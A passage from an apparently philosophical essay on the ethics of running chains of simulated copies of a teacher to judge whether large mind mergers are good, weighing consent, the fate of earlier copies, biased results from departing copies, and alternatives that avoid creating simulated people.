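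A chain of copies would involve much of the same treatment, and many of the safeguards that make its verdict more reliable would make this worse. Trial versions of C5, comparison copies who skip a step, and extra chains all require creating more people. The clipboard experiment requires deception. Showing a low rate of false passes would take 3,000 trials on known bad worlds. With ten copies in each chain, that is 30,000 copies, and the last one in every chain would have to study something like a planet full of screaming.

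It is also unclear what happens to C4 when C5 takes over. The operator could let her go on living, which uses computing power, or store her so that someone can restart her later. If he deletes her, he might say that nobody has died, because C5 remembers being C4 and carries on her work. But one argument for great mergers is that the minds in them survive in this same way, so he would be relying on an answer to much the same question that he started the chain to settle.

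### Consent from people made for the purpose

The teacher can volunteer to be copied, as people volunteer for drug trials. C1 then wakes up inside a computer, clearly remembering that she agreed to this that morning. That agreement counts for something, but the teacher may have been thinking mainly of the version of herself who would go home afterwards. C1 doesn't go home, and she might see the agreement differently.

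The consent of later copies is worth less. C4 can agree to C5's creation but can't consent on her behalf, and C5 can't consent before she exists. The operator also chooses which C5 to make. If he picks one who is delighted to take part, her delight has the same weakness as her gladness about the injection. Emma's makers modify her until her values feel authentic to her, so even a sincere "yes" would show little.

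The operator could let copies leave whenever they liked and promise them a decent life afterwards. This would be much fairer, but it could distort the result. Suppose 100 chains would have produced 60 rejections and 40 approvals, but in half of the chains heading for rejection, the copies leave because they can't bear to watch more minds disappear into mergers. The operator would then count 30 rejections and 40 approvals. He should record every departure and ask the reason for it, since the reason may be evidence about whether the outcome is good.

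### Doing without the copies

He could avoid most of these wrongs by relying on real people who change over time, as the delegation scheme does where it can. The teacher could spend ten years studying mergers with colleagues she chose. She could agree to each stage or stop, and nobody would have to end her to get her successor. There would also be no simulation to get wrong. But she would think at human speed, might never understand the planet, and could take only one path, so nobody could see where the others led. Delay is also a drawback if the planet already exists, because with one great merger of 4,000 minds every four weeks, about 520,000 minds would go into mergers while she studied.

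The alternative is to make predictions without creating a mind, which Yudkowsky also hoped for. This should be safe for easy questions, such as the one about the teacher's sister. For hard ones, the AI may have to model the teacher's reasoning in such detail that the model is a person too. Nobody knows whether accurate prediction always requires this, and there is no agreed test an AI could use to decide when to stop. An operator could at least make rough predictions first and consider running copies only if those predictions disagreed. Many copies would then not have to study planets full of screaming, but the rough predictions would probably disagree about the merging planet.
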